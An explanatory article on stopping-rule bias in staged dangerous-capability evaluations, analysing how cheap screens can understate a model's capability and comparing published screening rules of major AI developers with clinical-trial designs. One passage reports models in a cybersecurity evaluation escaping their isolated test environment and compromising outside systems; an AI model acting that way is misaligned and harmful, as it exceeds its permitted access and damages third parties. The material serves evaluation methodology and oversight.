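# Stopping-rule bias in staged dangerous-capability evaluations: do results reported after a screen understate capability?

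## How a staged capability evaluation works

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a power company's network or producing a virus. Some developers run these tests in two stages. The first stage, the *screen*, is a cheap and usually automated test. If the model scores high enough, the developer pays for a second, much more expensive stage, the *deep evaluation*, which may involve many more runs, probing by experts, or a study with human participants. If the model scores low, testing ends and the screen score is the result.

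The *stopping rule* determines, from a model's screen score, whether testing stops or continues. Developers may write it down in advance or leave it unwritten. Either way, the amount of testing depends on chance variation in the early results. Only models that do well on the screen get the full set of runs, so a model that does badly by chance never gets the extra runs that might have offset its bad luck. Medical statisticians have known for decades that this kind of dependence can distort the final results of a clinical trial. This distortion is stopping-rule bias, and in dangerous-capability evaluations the worry is that it makes models look weaker than they are.

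### From a capability to a score

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies defines a skill as dangerous if it substantially reduces one of the obstacles on a plausible route to harm. A good explanation of uranium enrichment does little for someone without centrifuges, but it might be more useful to a state that already has them. On this view, danger depends on the user as well as the model, so a test result alone cannot establish it.

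*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind evaluates dangerous capabilities. Its staff first work out plausible ways someone could use a model to cause severe harm. They then build a suite of tasks that represent the capabilities such a plan would need, and try to get the model to score highly. They also set *capability thresholds*, the levels of dangerous capability at which the developer says it needs stronger safeguards, and tie each one to a measurable score. A result below that score supports what the paper calls an inability argument, that the model cannot do the harm and so needs no special mitigations.

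Those scores can affect which safeguards a developer adds. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Many of these plans rely on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls if-then commitments. In the report's example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the developer adds tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

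*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing power that evaluators use to draw out a model's best performance. Every score reflects both the model and the particular elicitation used. Shah and colleagues concede that a bad actor may put much more effort into elicitation than the developer did. Weak elicitation can make a model look less capable than it is, and no later statistical adjustment will correct that. Stopping-rule bias is a separate problem that would remain even if elicitation were perfect.

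### Why the cheap test comes first

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) identifies three main methods for evaluating misuse risk: automated tests, expert red-teaming (specialists probe the model for ways to misuse it) and human uplift trials, which measure how much better people do with the model than without it. Automated tests scale easily. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, and a developer can run it on every new version of a model with very little supervision.

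*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most ambitious uplift trial so far. The trial recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave about half of them access to leading AI models. Everyone then spent eight weeks attempting the steps of a workflow for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions, which comes to more than 22,000 hours of paid time in a biosafety laboratory, not counting the ethics review, the blinded assessors or the DNA sequencing. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the trial, and the organisers had to add them. The paper appeared six months after the last session.

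Studies that need no laboratory are slow too. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds worked through written and multiple-choice tasks over two months. Deep evaluations of hacking ability take less of people's time, but they need secure containment, which can fail. Musheno recounts OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face.

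Nobody can run a full evaluation on every version of every model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) advises developers to use benchmark scores as a stand-in for uplift and to run rigorous human studies on the highest-priority scenarios. This is close to a staged evaluation, which also needs a rule for deciding which models go on to the more demanding test. A score that takes little effort to obtain is the obvious candidate for that rule.

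### The same structure in a clinical trial

Drug trials have long worked this way. In a *group-sequential* trial, statisticians analyse the results after each new group of patients, at points they chose in advance, and may end the trial at any of these interim analyses. They stop for efficacy if the evidence that the drug works is already compelling, or for *futility* if the trial looks unlikely to show a benefit.

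The simplest version of a staged clinical trial has two stages, one group of patients and no comparison arm. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* (Robertson, Choodari‐Oskooei and colleagues, 2022), a review of 145 papers, gives Simon's two-stage design as a common example. Doctors treat a first batch of patients. If too few respond, the trial stops for futility. Otherwise, doctors treat a second batch and count the responses from both. A staged capability evaluation has the same structure, with runs of an AI model in place of patients and successful runs in place of responses. Screening a model out corresponds to stopping for futility, and promoting it to the deep evaluation corresponds to going on to the second batch.

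The more serious mistake in a drug trial is the opposite of the more serious one in a capability evaluation. Drug regulators guard above all against declaring a useless drug effective. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline developed jointly by regulators and drug companies from several regions, treats control of such false positives as essential to regulatory decisions. It gives the chance of missing a drug that works one sentence at the end of the same passage. Futility stopping suits these priorities because a trial that ends early without a finding of benefit cannot produce a false positive. The same priorities explain why FDA generally recommends *non-binding* futility rules, which the people in charge may override without raising the risk of a false positive above its planned limit.

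In a capability evaluation, a low score is the favorable result, and a developer that screens a model out will probably release it without the stronger safeguards. Screening out a model whose true capability is at or above the threshold is a *false clearance*. Sending a harmless model on to the next stage only wastes some money and a few weeks. The medical equivalent of a false clearance is a trial wrongly stopped for futility, which deprives patients of a useful drug but doesn't put a bad one on the market.

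If the claim that needs proof is "this model is below the threshold", as in the inability argument, a developer who screens the model out has accepted that claim early, on part of the data. The equivalent in a clinical trial is stopping early for *efficacy*, and regulators are much stricter about that than about stopping for futility. FDA says efficacy rules typically demand highly persuasive results, both in the size of the effect and in the strength of the evidence for it. A screen works mechanically like a futility rule, but a false clearance is the kind of error that efficacy rules exist to prevent. Anyone who borrows a trial method for capability evaluations therefore has to check whether it was designed for stopping for futility or for efficacy.

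### Estimate, bias, interval, coverage

A model's *true success rate*, written *p*, is the share of runs it would pass if evaluators could run it without limit on the same tasks, under the same elicitation. Evaluators can't observe *p* directly, so they calculate an *estimate* of it from a limited number of runs. A model that passes 3 runs out of 20 has an estimated success rate of 0.15.

*Bias* is the average error of an estimate over many repetitions of the same procedure. Suppose a faulty grading script marks one success in five as a failure. For a model with a *p* of 0.15, the estimates will average 0.12 however many runs each one uses, so the bias is −0.03.

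Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, define bias the same way in a mathematical model of capability testing, but their estimate is the highest level of danger that any test detects. They assume that an AI system fails every test above its real level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. Luck can push a success rate in either direction, so the effect of a stopping rule on its bias takes some work to determine.

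A *confidence interval* is a range of values, calculated from the data by a method that should capture the true value a stated share of the time. For 3 successes in 20 runs, the standard exact method gives a wide 95% interval, from about 0.03 to 0.38. Expensive studies can leave wide intervals too. In a trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of the 77 participants with AI models completed the core laboratory sequence, against 5 of the 76 without. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Those data are consistent with AI assistance cutting novices' success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

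*Coverage* is how often a procedure's intervals contain the true value over repeated use. A 95% interval aims for 95% coverage, but its actual coverage may differ. The exact method tends to produce intervals that are wider than necessary. With 20 runs and a *p* of 0.15, its intervals contain 0.15 about 98% of the time. That calculation assumes that evaluators always do exactly 20 runs, whatever the results.

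### A worked example

In this example, a model has a true success rate of 0.15, and the screen consists of 20 independent runs. If the model succeeds in 2 or fewer, the evaluators stop. If it succeeds in 3 or more, they promote it to the deep evaluation, which adds 80 runs of the same kind. In either case, they report the *pooled estimate*, which is all successes divided by all runs (20 if they stopped, 100 if they continued).

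Assuming that both stages measure the same thing is a large simplification. In practice, the screen may be a set of quiz questions, while the deep evaluation may put novices in a laboratory. But if the stages differ, any gap between their results could come from the difference in tasks, so it helps to isolate the effect of the stopping rule first and drop the assumption later.

On average this model passes 3 of the 20 screening runs, which is exactly the mark for promotion. Chance therefore decides a great deal. The probability that the evaluators stop is the probability of 0, 1 or 2 successes:

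P(stop) = 0.85²⁰ + 20 × 0.15 × 0.85¹⁹ + 190 × 0.15² × 0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.039 + 0.137 + 0.229 ≈ 0.405

So the evaluators screen out this model, which has a *p* of 0.15, about two times in five. If the capability threshold corresponds to a success rate of 0.15 or lower, each of those stops is a false clearance. The rule is much more accurate in clear cases. It stops a model with a *p* of 0.02 about 99% of the time and lets through a model with a *p* of 0.40 more than 99% of the time. It also reduces the average number of runs for the model at 0.15 from 100 to about 68.

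Whether the reported number is too low depends on which evaluations one averages over. Robertson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bias. *Unconditional bias* is the average error over all the ways a trial could have gone. *Conditional bias* is the average error within some subset of them, such as the trials that stopped at the first look. The two can differ, even in sign, and a single published score always comes from an evaluation that ended at one particular stage.

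For the model at 0.15, we can ask separately whether the pooled estimate understates capability among evaluations that stopped at the screen, among those that went on to the full 100 runs, and on average across both groups, weighted by how often each occurs.

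## What developers' screening rules say

The stopping rule in the worked example is one sentence long and lets a reader calculate how often the evaluators will screen out a model with a given *p*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published documents on how they decide which models get more testing, but none contains a rule that complete. The developers also disagree about what a screen should detect, as some screens test for a dangerous level of capability and others for a large improvement over an earlier model.

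### Screens for a dangerous level of capability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two capability thresholds in each area. A model that reaches the lower threshold, High, needs stronger security and, in most cases, safeguards against misuse before release. A model that reaches the higher threshold, Critical, needs safeguards even during development. In biology, a High model can meaningfully help a novice make a known threat. A Critical model can, for example, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

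Before deployment, OpenAI puts every model that the framework covers through "scalable evaluations", automated tests that measure proxies for the dangerous capability. These tests have "indicative thresholds", performance levels that OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that a model may have reached High or Critical. The expensive stage consists of "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies by outside evaluators. So the scalable evaluations are a screen and the indicative thresholds are its cut-offs, but the framework doesn't give the thresholds' values.

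OpenAI also plans "periodic deeper dives" to validate the scalable evaluations. If it runs these on a fixed schedule, whatever a model's score, some low-scoring models will get a deep evaluation too, and OpenAI can count how many of them the screen would have wrongly cleared. But the framework doesn't specify a schedule.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has a similar arrangement. Google calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It runs "early warning evaluations" built around specific threat scenarios and sets an "alert threshold" for each level, which may draw on expert assessments and other information as well as test results. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google analyses how close the model is to the Critical Capability Level, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan.

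Google sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than the capability levels because it wants a warning if a model might reach a level before the next full assessment. This buffer also protects against false clearance, since a model that has reached the level would have to score below a threshold set for weaker models. The protection depends heavily on the size of the buffer. In the worked example, the cut-off was 3 successes in 20 runs. If the capability threshold corresponds to a *p* of 0.20, a model exactly at the threshold will miss the cut-off about 21% of the time. At a *p* of 0.30, it will miss 3.5% of the time. A marginal buffer on a short test therefore leaves a substantial risk of false clearance, and Google doesn't publish the size of its buffers.

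### Screens for change since an earlier model

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since replaced, began with a different kind of screen, a "preliminary assessment" in which Anthropic compared a new model with the last one to undergo a "comprehensive assessment". If the new model was "notably more capable", it needed a comprehensive assessment of its own.

Either of two things could trigger this. One was an improvement on automated tests in risk-relevant areas at least as large as Anthropic would expect from training the older model with four times as much computing power (a 4x gain in "effective compute"). The other was the passage of six months, which Anthropic used as a rough measure of accumulated progress in fine-tuning and elicitation.

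Comparing each model with the last fully assessed model, rather than the last one released, stops a developer from passing a threshold unnoticed through small improvements. Suppose each model improves on its predecessor by 1.9x in effective compute. No model is 4x better than the one before it, but the second successor is 3.6x better than the last fully assessed model and the third is 6.9x better, so the third gets a comprehensive assessment.

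The calendar trigger also has a statistical advantage. It starts testing after six months whatever the automated tests show, so that testing is free of stopping-rule bias. Bad luck on the automated tests can hide a 4x gain, but the calendar trigger limits how long this can delay a full assessment.

Frequent deep evaluations can be rushed, however. Anthropic's interval was three months until October 2024. When it announced the longer interval in its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), it admitted that its latest round of evaluations had finished three days late and that some had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. The company judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low, but it wanted to avoid rushed work in future. A fixed schedule removes one source of error but can make under-elicitation worse.

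Google also screens for change, but only after a model's first release. A new frontier model gets a full "critical capability assessment" before its first external deployment, except possibly for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, Google first looks at characteristics such as size, provenance and scores on general benchmarks, and it may add lighter early warning evaluations. It repeats the full assessment only if the version has meaningful new capabilities or material performance gains that Google believes could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

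That screen may have to catch a later version that is considerably more dangerous than the one Google fully assessed. Google treats versions as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, and OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before.

OpenAI has a gate of this kind before its scalable evaluations. It covers incremental updates and distilled models (models trained on a stronger model's outputs) if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". If OpenAI has decided that a parent model is below High, models it distils or fine-tunes from that parent ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Wrongly clearing the parent could therefore mean wrongly clearing the models derived from it.

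### Who decides, and whether the rule binds

At OpenAI, scores go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders. If no score crosses the indicative threshold for its test, the group "may conclude" that the model is below High and recommend no further action. If the group wants more evidence, it can recommend a deep dive. It can also decide that the model has crossed a capability threshold and move directly to safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

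The rule doesn't require the group to stop testing after a low score or to do a deep dive after a high one, even if the model may be near Critical. In the worked example, testing could stop early only after a low score. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with a very high score can also skip the deep dive, which leaves deep dives mainly for the cases in between.

Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, could order a comprehensive assessment for a model that had met neither trigger. The policy gave the officer no power to waive the assessment for a model that had met a trigger. This is close to a non-binding futility rule in a drug trial. Allowing discretion only in this direction is sensible if false clearance is the worse error, although any unrecorded override makes the chance of stopping harder to calculate.

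Google's response plan may include updating an alert threshold if a model reaches it but Google judges the model still distant from the Critical Capability Level, with acceptable risks. When experts investigate an alert and find no danger, that suggests the alert came too early, and a threshold that keeps producing such alerts wastes expert time. But raising the threshold makes the next model more likely to fall short of it, even if that model is more dangerous than the one the experts examined. Google also says that it may adjust thresholds or test more often if rapid progress makes the buffer inadequate, so thresholds could also be lowered.

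OpenAI, for example, recently decided to continue testing its model Astra. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, the company disclosed that internal evaluations over the previous few days had shown significant advances in cybersecurity. Based on these results and expert assessments, it had concluded that it could not "rule out" Critical capability. More evaluations followed, and 25 days later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

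One route to the Critical threshold in cybersecurity is the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Someone has to judge how many systems count as "many" and how hardened they must be, so an automated score alone is unlikely to settle whether a model meets the threshold. Astra was a comparatively easy case for a screen because its early results pointed to a large advance, so we can infer little from it about how OpenAI would treat a model that scored just under an indicative threshold. The rules may also change soon, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

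### What happens after a low score

Anthropic's 2025 policy had the firmest stopping rule. If a model was below the "notably more capable" standard, "no further testing is necessary". If a model went on to the comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any relevant capability threshold. If it couldn't, it would treat the model as having passed the threshold, which meant stronger safeguards. The burden of proof was therefore reversed after the screen, which had required further testing only if something showed a large change.

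Google accepts the risk of further developing and deploying a model if its assessment finds that the model has reached none of the company's capability thresholds. It also monitors models after release and may use what it learns in later assessments. If an updated version doesn't qualify for a new full assessment, the earlier assessment continues to apply.

OpenAI is more cautious about what a low score means. It treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because prompting methods and tools keep improving. It repeats this in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with Californian and European rules, including the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. When it released the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious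 risks.

A score is called a "lower bound" because better elicitation might raise it, but chance can put a score above the true success rate under the same elicitation. A model with a true success rate (*p*) of 0.15 will score 0.20 or more on about 35% of 20-run screens. Treating every score as a minimum is a reasonable precaution against future improvements in prompting, but it doesn't show how far an unlucky screen has understated the model's capability or how to correct for it.

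OpenAI adds that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability even if passing them doesn't mean a model has reached the threshold. Many tests that are easy to run probably work like this. A model that can't answer basic virology questions is unlikely to guide a novice through the laboratory work, but a model may answer them correctly and still be unable to give that guidance. OpenAI would then rely on such a test mainly when the score is low, which is when bad luck can lead it to clear a model wrongly. OpenAI has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, but that safeguard only helps if someone is still in doubt after seeing a low score.

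Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, no longer uses a preliminary assessment to decide which models get deeper testing. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and includes their capability evaluation results. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The policy doesn't define "significantly" numerically, and it requires a published analysis of such a model rather than a specified test. A model below this threshold still appears in the next Risk Report if it remains in public use. A mistaken judgement could therefore delay the public analysis by several months, but the policy doesn't specify how deeply Anthropic must test each model in the meantime.

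### How explicit the rules are

| Rule | What the developer looks at | Cut-off | Who decides | Is it binding? | If the model falls below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Automated proxy tests | Indicative thresholds, values not given | Safety Advisory Group recommends; leadership decides | No, in either direction | The group may recommend no further action |
| Google, 2026, alert thresholds | Early warning evaluations, expert assessments, other evidence | Alert thresholds, values not given | Google, with experts as needed | Further analysis follows an alert, but Google may then update the threshold | Google accepts the risk if the full assessment finds no capability threshold reached |
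| Google, 2026, later versions of a model | Size, provenance, general benchmarks, sometimes light early warning evaluations | "Material" gains that could undermine the earlier risk decision | Google | Depends on Google's judgement of the gains | The earlier assessment continues to apply |
| Anthropic, 2025, since replaced | Gain over the last fully assessed model | 4x effective compute, or six months | Triggers set in the policy; the Responsible Scaling Officer could add assessments | Yes for further testing; the officer could override a stop | No further testing necessary |
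| Anthropic, 2026 | Capability relative to models already analysed in public | "Significantly more capable" | Anthropic | A published analysis must follow a positive judgement | The model waits for the next Risk Report |

Only Anthropic's 2025 policy gave numbers for deciding whether to test further, and version 3.4 includes neither of them. Those two numbers weren't enough to calculate how often the screen would miss a dangerous model. The calculation would also require the number of test runs and the error in the estimate of effective compute, a metric that Anthropic described as an open research question.

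Developers have reasons for leaving the rules loose. When it dropped prespecified evaluations in 2024, Anthropic argued that predefined tests can miss emerging risks or prove too conservative, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. These are good arguments against fixing one test for years, but much weaker ones against disclosing the details afterwards. A developer could change its tests for every model and still publish, with each result, its cut-off, the planned number of runs at each stage and whether anyone overrode the rule. An outside statistician could then repeat the worked example's calculation for a real screen.

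## When the reported score is too low, and when it is too high

In the worked example, the model has a *p* of 0.15, and evaluators add the 80 deep runs only if it passes at least 3 of the 20 screening runs. The pooled estimate is far too low if they stop after the screen, slightly too high if they continue, and too low on average.

If the evaluators stop, they have seen 0, 1 or 2 successes, so they report a rate of 0, 0.05 or 0.10, all below the true rate. Weighting each count by its probability gives the average number of successes in a stopped screen:

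(0 × 0.039 + 1 × 0.137 + 2 × 0.229) / 0.405 ≈ 1.47

Dividing by 20 runs gives an average reported rate of about 0.074, half the true one.

A promoted model has usually been lucky in its screen, which contains 4.04 successes on average instead of the 3 expected at *p* = 0.15. The 80 deep runs add 12 on average, for a total of 16.04 successes in 100 runs, or a rate of 0.160. Averaged over both outcomes of the screen, the reported rate is 0.405 × 0.074 + 0.595 × 0.160 ≈ 0.125, so the unconditional bias is about −0.025.

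The deep runs are unbiased on their own. Evaluators commit to all 80 before seeing any of the results, so the runs average 0.15 however lucky the screen was. Porcher and Desseaux (2012) make the same point about the second batch of patients in Simon's two-stage design in *What inference for two-stage phase II trials?*

Futility rules in drug trials produce the same pattern. Walter, Han and colleagues (2020) report in *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* that trials that stop for futility tend to underestimate the treatment's effect, possibly by a lot. Trials that could have stopped but continued overestimate it somewhat, and the overall bias is towards underestimation.

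### Why good and bad luck don't cancel

If evaluators always reported the screen score alone, whether or not they tested further, the errors would average exactly zero. Stopped screens make up 40.5% of the total and score 0.076 below 0.15 on average, which contributes −0.031 to the average error. Promoted screens make up the other 59.5% and score 0.052 above 0.15 on average, which contributes +0.031.

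In the pooled estimate, these two errors no longer cancel. After promotion, the screen supplies only 20 of the 100 runs, so its excess of 0.052 shrinks to 0.010. After a stop, the screen supplies all the runs, so its shortfall stays at 0.076. Stopped evaluations contribute −0.031 to the bias and promoted ones contribute +0.006, for a total of −0.025.

Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. People avoid things that went badly the first time, so they rarely discover that the first experience was unrepresentative. They do discover this after an unusually good first experience, because they try again. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the effect can occur without complete avoidance. In his example, a learner takes two draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then ten more if their average is positive but only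 one more if it is negative. The expected average of all the draws is −0.141, and the average is negative about 59% of the time.

Giving low-scoring models a few extra runs reduces the bias without removing it. If the evaluators in the worked example add 10 runs after every failed screen and then stop, the average reported score for a screened-out model rises from 0.074 to 0.099, and the unconditional bias shrinks from −0.025 to −0.014. Only about 40% of evaluations need the extra runs, so this adds an average of about four runs per evaluation.

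### The bias as a formula

Call the number of screening runs n₁ and the number of deep runs n₂. Let S₁ be the share of screening runs that the model passes and S₂ the share of deep runs. Let D equal 1 if the evaluators promote the model and 0 if they stop. Then

pooled estimate = S₁ + D × [n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)] × (S₂ − S₁)

If D is 0, this leaves the screen score. If D is 1, it gives all successes divided by all runs.

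To find the bias, we take the average of each term. S₁ averages *p*, because the screen always runs in full. The deep runs average *p* whatever happened on the screen, so D × S₂ averages *p* × P(promote). The remaining term, D × S₁, would have the same average if promotion had nothing to do with the screen score. Since it does, we have to add the covariance of S₁ and D, which measures how strongly the two rise and fall together. The two *p* × P(promote) terms cancel, and what remains is

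bias = −[n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)] × Cov(S₁, D)

In the worked example the covariance is 0.031 and the fraction is 80/100, so the bias is −0.025, as before.

When a higher score makes promotion more likely, the covariance is positive and the bias is negative. The derivation does not require a sharp cut-off or a written rule. A committee that weighs the scores informally, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may, produces the same kind of bias if it is more likely to order a deep dive after a higher score. If promotion depends only on the calendar, the covariance and the bias are both zero. The derivation assumes that both stages have the same true success rate.

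Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, prove a more general result that covers testing with many stages as well as two. A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses which of several options to sample. The bias of an option's sample average equals minus the covariance between that average and the number of samples taken from the option, divided by the expected number of those samples.

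Their proof relies on the expected total of successes always being *p* times the expected number of runs. In the worked example, this gives an average of 10.1 successes in 67.6 runs, a ratio of 0.15. If evaluators repeated the whole procedure a thousand times on this model and divided all the successes by all the runs, they would get very close to 0.15. If they averaged the thousand reported rates instead, they would get about 0.125, because a 20-run report would count as much as a 100-run report. In practice, a developer evaluates a given model once and publishes one rate.

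For a pass/fail test that promotes a model at *c* successes or more, the covariance has a simple form:

Cov(S₁, D) = p × (1 − p) × P(exactly c − 1 successes in n₁ − 1 runs)

A single run can change the decision only if the other runs leave the model one success short of the cut-off. With 20 runs and a cut-off of 3, the covariance is largest when *p* is 3/21, or about 0.14. The unconditional bias is therefore worst for models close to the cut-off.

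### Where the understatement is large

The table gives exact calculations for a 20-run screen. The first six rows vary only the model, and the last four keep *p* at 0.15 and vary the design.

| True rate | Successes needed for promotion | Deep runs | Chance of a stop | Average report after a stop | Average report after promotion | Average report overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3 | 80 | 99% | 0.019 | 0.047 | 0.019 |
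| 0.10 | 3 | 80 | 68% | 0.062 | 0.116 | 0.079 |
| 0.15 | 3 | 80 | 40% | 0.074 | 0.160 | 0.125 |
| 0.20 | 3 | 80 | 21% | 0.080 | 0.206 | 0.180 |
| 0.30 | 3 | 80 | 3.5% | 0.088 | 0.302 | 0.294 |
| 0.40 | 3 | 80 | 0.4% | 0.092 | 0.400 | 0.399 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 80 | 18% | 0.039 | 0.155 | 0.134 |
| 0.15 | 5 | 80 | 83% | 0.124 | 0.176 | 0.133 |
| 0.15 | 3 | 20 | 40% | 0.074 | 0.176 | 0.135 |
| 0.15 | 3 | 380 | 40% | 0.074 | 0.153 | 0.121 |

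The overall bias nearly vanishes for very weak and very strong models, because the screen would almost always give the same result if it were repeated on the same model. Walter and colleagues note that the overall bias is often small in drug trials too, because few trials stop early. They worry more about bias in the trials that do stop. A capability screen has to stop often to save much money, so a small overall bias is even less reassuring for capability evaluations.

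Rates reported after a stop differ little between capable models. They average 0.062 for a model with a true rate of 0.10 and 0.092 for one with a true rate of 0.40, because the rule stops only models that score 0.10 or lower on the screen. The understatement is larger for more capable models, but also rarer. A model with a true rate of 0.30 fails the screen about once in 28 attempts, and when it does, the published rate averages less than a third of the true rate.

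How much this matters depends on which models a developer tests. Suppose it screens 100 models, 90 with a *p* of 0.02 and 10 with a *p* of 0.20. It will screen out about 89 of the weak models, with an average score of 0.019, which is almost exactly right, and about two of the strong ones, with an average score of 0.080 rather than 0.20. Most of the low scores are accurate, but nobody can tell from the scores alone which two are far too low.

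A smaller bias doesn't always mean a better evaluation. Raising the cut-off from 3 to 5 brings the average score reported after a stop from 0.074 up to 0.124, much closer to the true rate of 0.15. But it also roughly doubles the chance of screening the model out, from 40% to 83%. If the capability threshold is 0.15 or lower, the stricter cut-off therefore produces about twice as many false clearances.

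Lengthening the deep evaluation from 80 runs to 380 increases the unconditional bias from −0.025 to −0.029, even though reports after promotion get closer to 0.15 and reports after a stop stay the same. Lucky screening results make reports after promotion too high, which partly offsets the low reports after a stop, and the extra runs shrink that offset. With no deep runs, the unconditional bias would be zero, but every report would rest on only 20 runs. For a reader with one published score, the conditional bias is more useful.

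A longer screen reduces the bias but requires more runs. If both stages are five times as long (100 and 400 runs) and the cut-off is 15 successes, reports after a stop average 0.119 for the model at 0.15, and the unconditional bias shrinks to −0.011. Bowden and Wason (2012), in *Identifying combined design and analysis procedures in two-stage trials*, found that designs with a lower expected number of patients generally gave worse estimates. Developers who want a screen with the fewest runs face the same trade-off.

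### Scores that are too high

Promotion biases the reported score upward, but usually only slightly, because the deep runs make up most of the total. The bias is larger for a weak model that passes the screen by chance. In the table, a model with a true rate of 0.02 has an average reported score of 0.047 when promoted, more than double its true rate, but it is promoted less than 1% of the time.

This makes it risky to apply an overall correction to an individual result. A reader who knows that staged evaluations understate capability on average might adjust a promoted model's score upwards and make it less accurate. Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, describe the reverse mistake. A company tests prototypes of an online service and stops testing each one once its average revenue is high enough. The averages are too high across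 all prototypes, but too low for the ones the company discards. From the overall bias, the company might wrongly conclude that the discarded prototypes are even worse than they looked. The paper calls this "a false sense of comfort", a description that would also fit trusting a low screen score.

The overall bias can change sign if evaluators stop after high scores as well as low ones, as OpenAI's framework allows. Lucky high scores are then reported without further testing, just as unlucky low ones are. Suppose the evaluators in the worked example also stop after 6 or more successes in the screen because they consider the matter settled. For the model with a true success rate of 0.15, the average reported score rises from 0.125 to 0.134, which is still too low. For a model with a true rate of 0.30, evaluators now stop after a high score 58% of the time, and the average rises from 0.294 to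 0.326, which is too high.

Adaptive data collection can make averages too low or too high, so general claims about the direction of bias need care. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved under fairly natural conditions that averages are too low when promising options get more data. Shin and colleagues considered that title misleading, because the result applies to an option and a sample size fixed in advance. They proved that stopping on good results, or choosing which option to report because it did well, pushes averages up. A developer that tries several prompts on the same small set of runs and reports only the best score is choosing what to report in this way, which may offset some of the understatement from an early stop.

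### Would a fixed-size test do any better?

A serious objection to blaming the stopping rule for all of this is that chance probably contributed to any result we single out for being extreme, whether or not the study could have stopped early. If we repeated the study, the result would tend to be less extreme, an effect called regression to the mean. The low average after a failed screen might therefore show only that we selected the low scores.

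Freidlin and Korn (2009), in *Stopping clinical trials early for benefit*, made a version of this argument about drug trials. Other researchers had warned that trials stopped early for good results exaggerate the benefit of treatment. Freidlin and Korn simulated trials under two standard stopping rules and compared the exaggeration in trials that stopped early with that in comparable positive trials of fixed size. They concluded that, with a well-designed monitoring plan, stopping has a negligible effect on the estimate once the trial has collected at least half of its planned information. Asikanius, Wolbers and colleagues (2026) still cite this result in *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features*. They accept that the conditional bias after an early stop can be substantial, but note that it is usually not much larger than in similar positive trials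 of fixed size.

The objection is right if the only alternative to a staged evaluation is a fixed test of 20 runs. For the model with a true success rate of 0.15, the 20-run tests with 2 or fewer successes have an average score of 0.074. The average after a failed screen is the same, because the data are the same. If a developer can't do more than 20 runs on every model, adding a second stage for the high scorers loses no accuracy.

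But the natural comparison is often with giving every model the full 100 runs. To select equally unlucky results from those full runs, we can take the lowest 40% of scores for the same model. These average 0.116, which is too low by 0.034, compared with 0.076 for stopped results. Selection alone therefore accounts for a little under half of the understatement after a stop.

If the evaluators had continued testing the models they screened out, the deep runs would have added 12 successes to the 1.47 from the average stopped screen, for a pooled estimate of 0.135. The shortfall after 100 runs would have been about 0.015 instead of 0.076. The other 0.061 is due to staging, because the evaluators skipped the 80 runs that would have diluted the bad luck in the screen. Multiplying 0.061 by the 40.5% chance of a stop gives 0.025, the entire unconditional bias.

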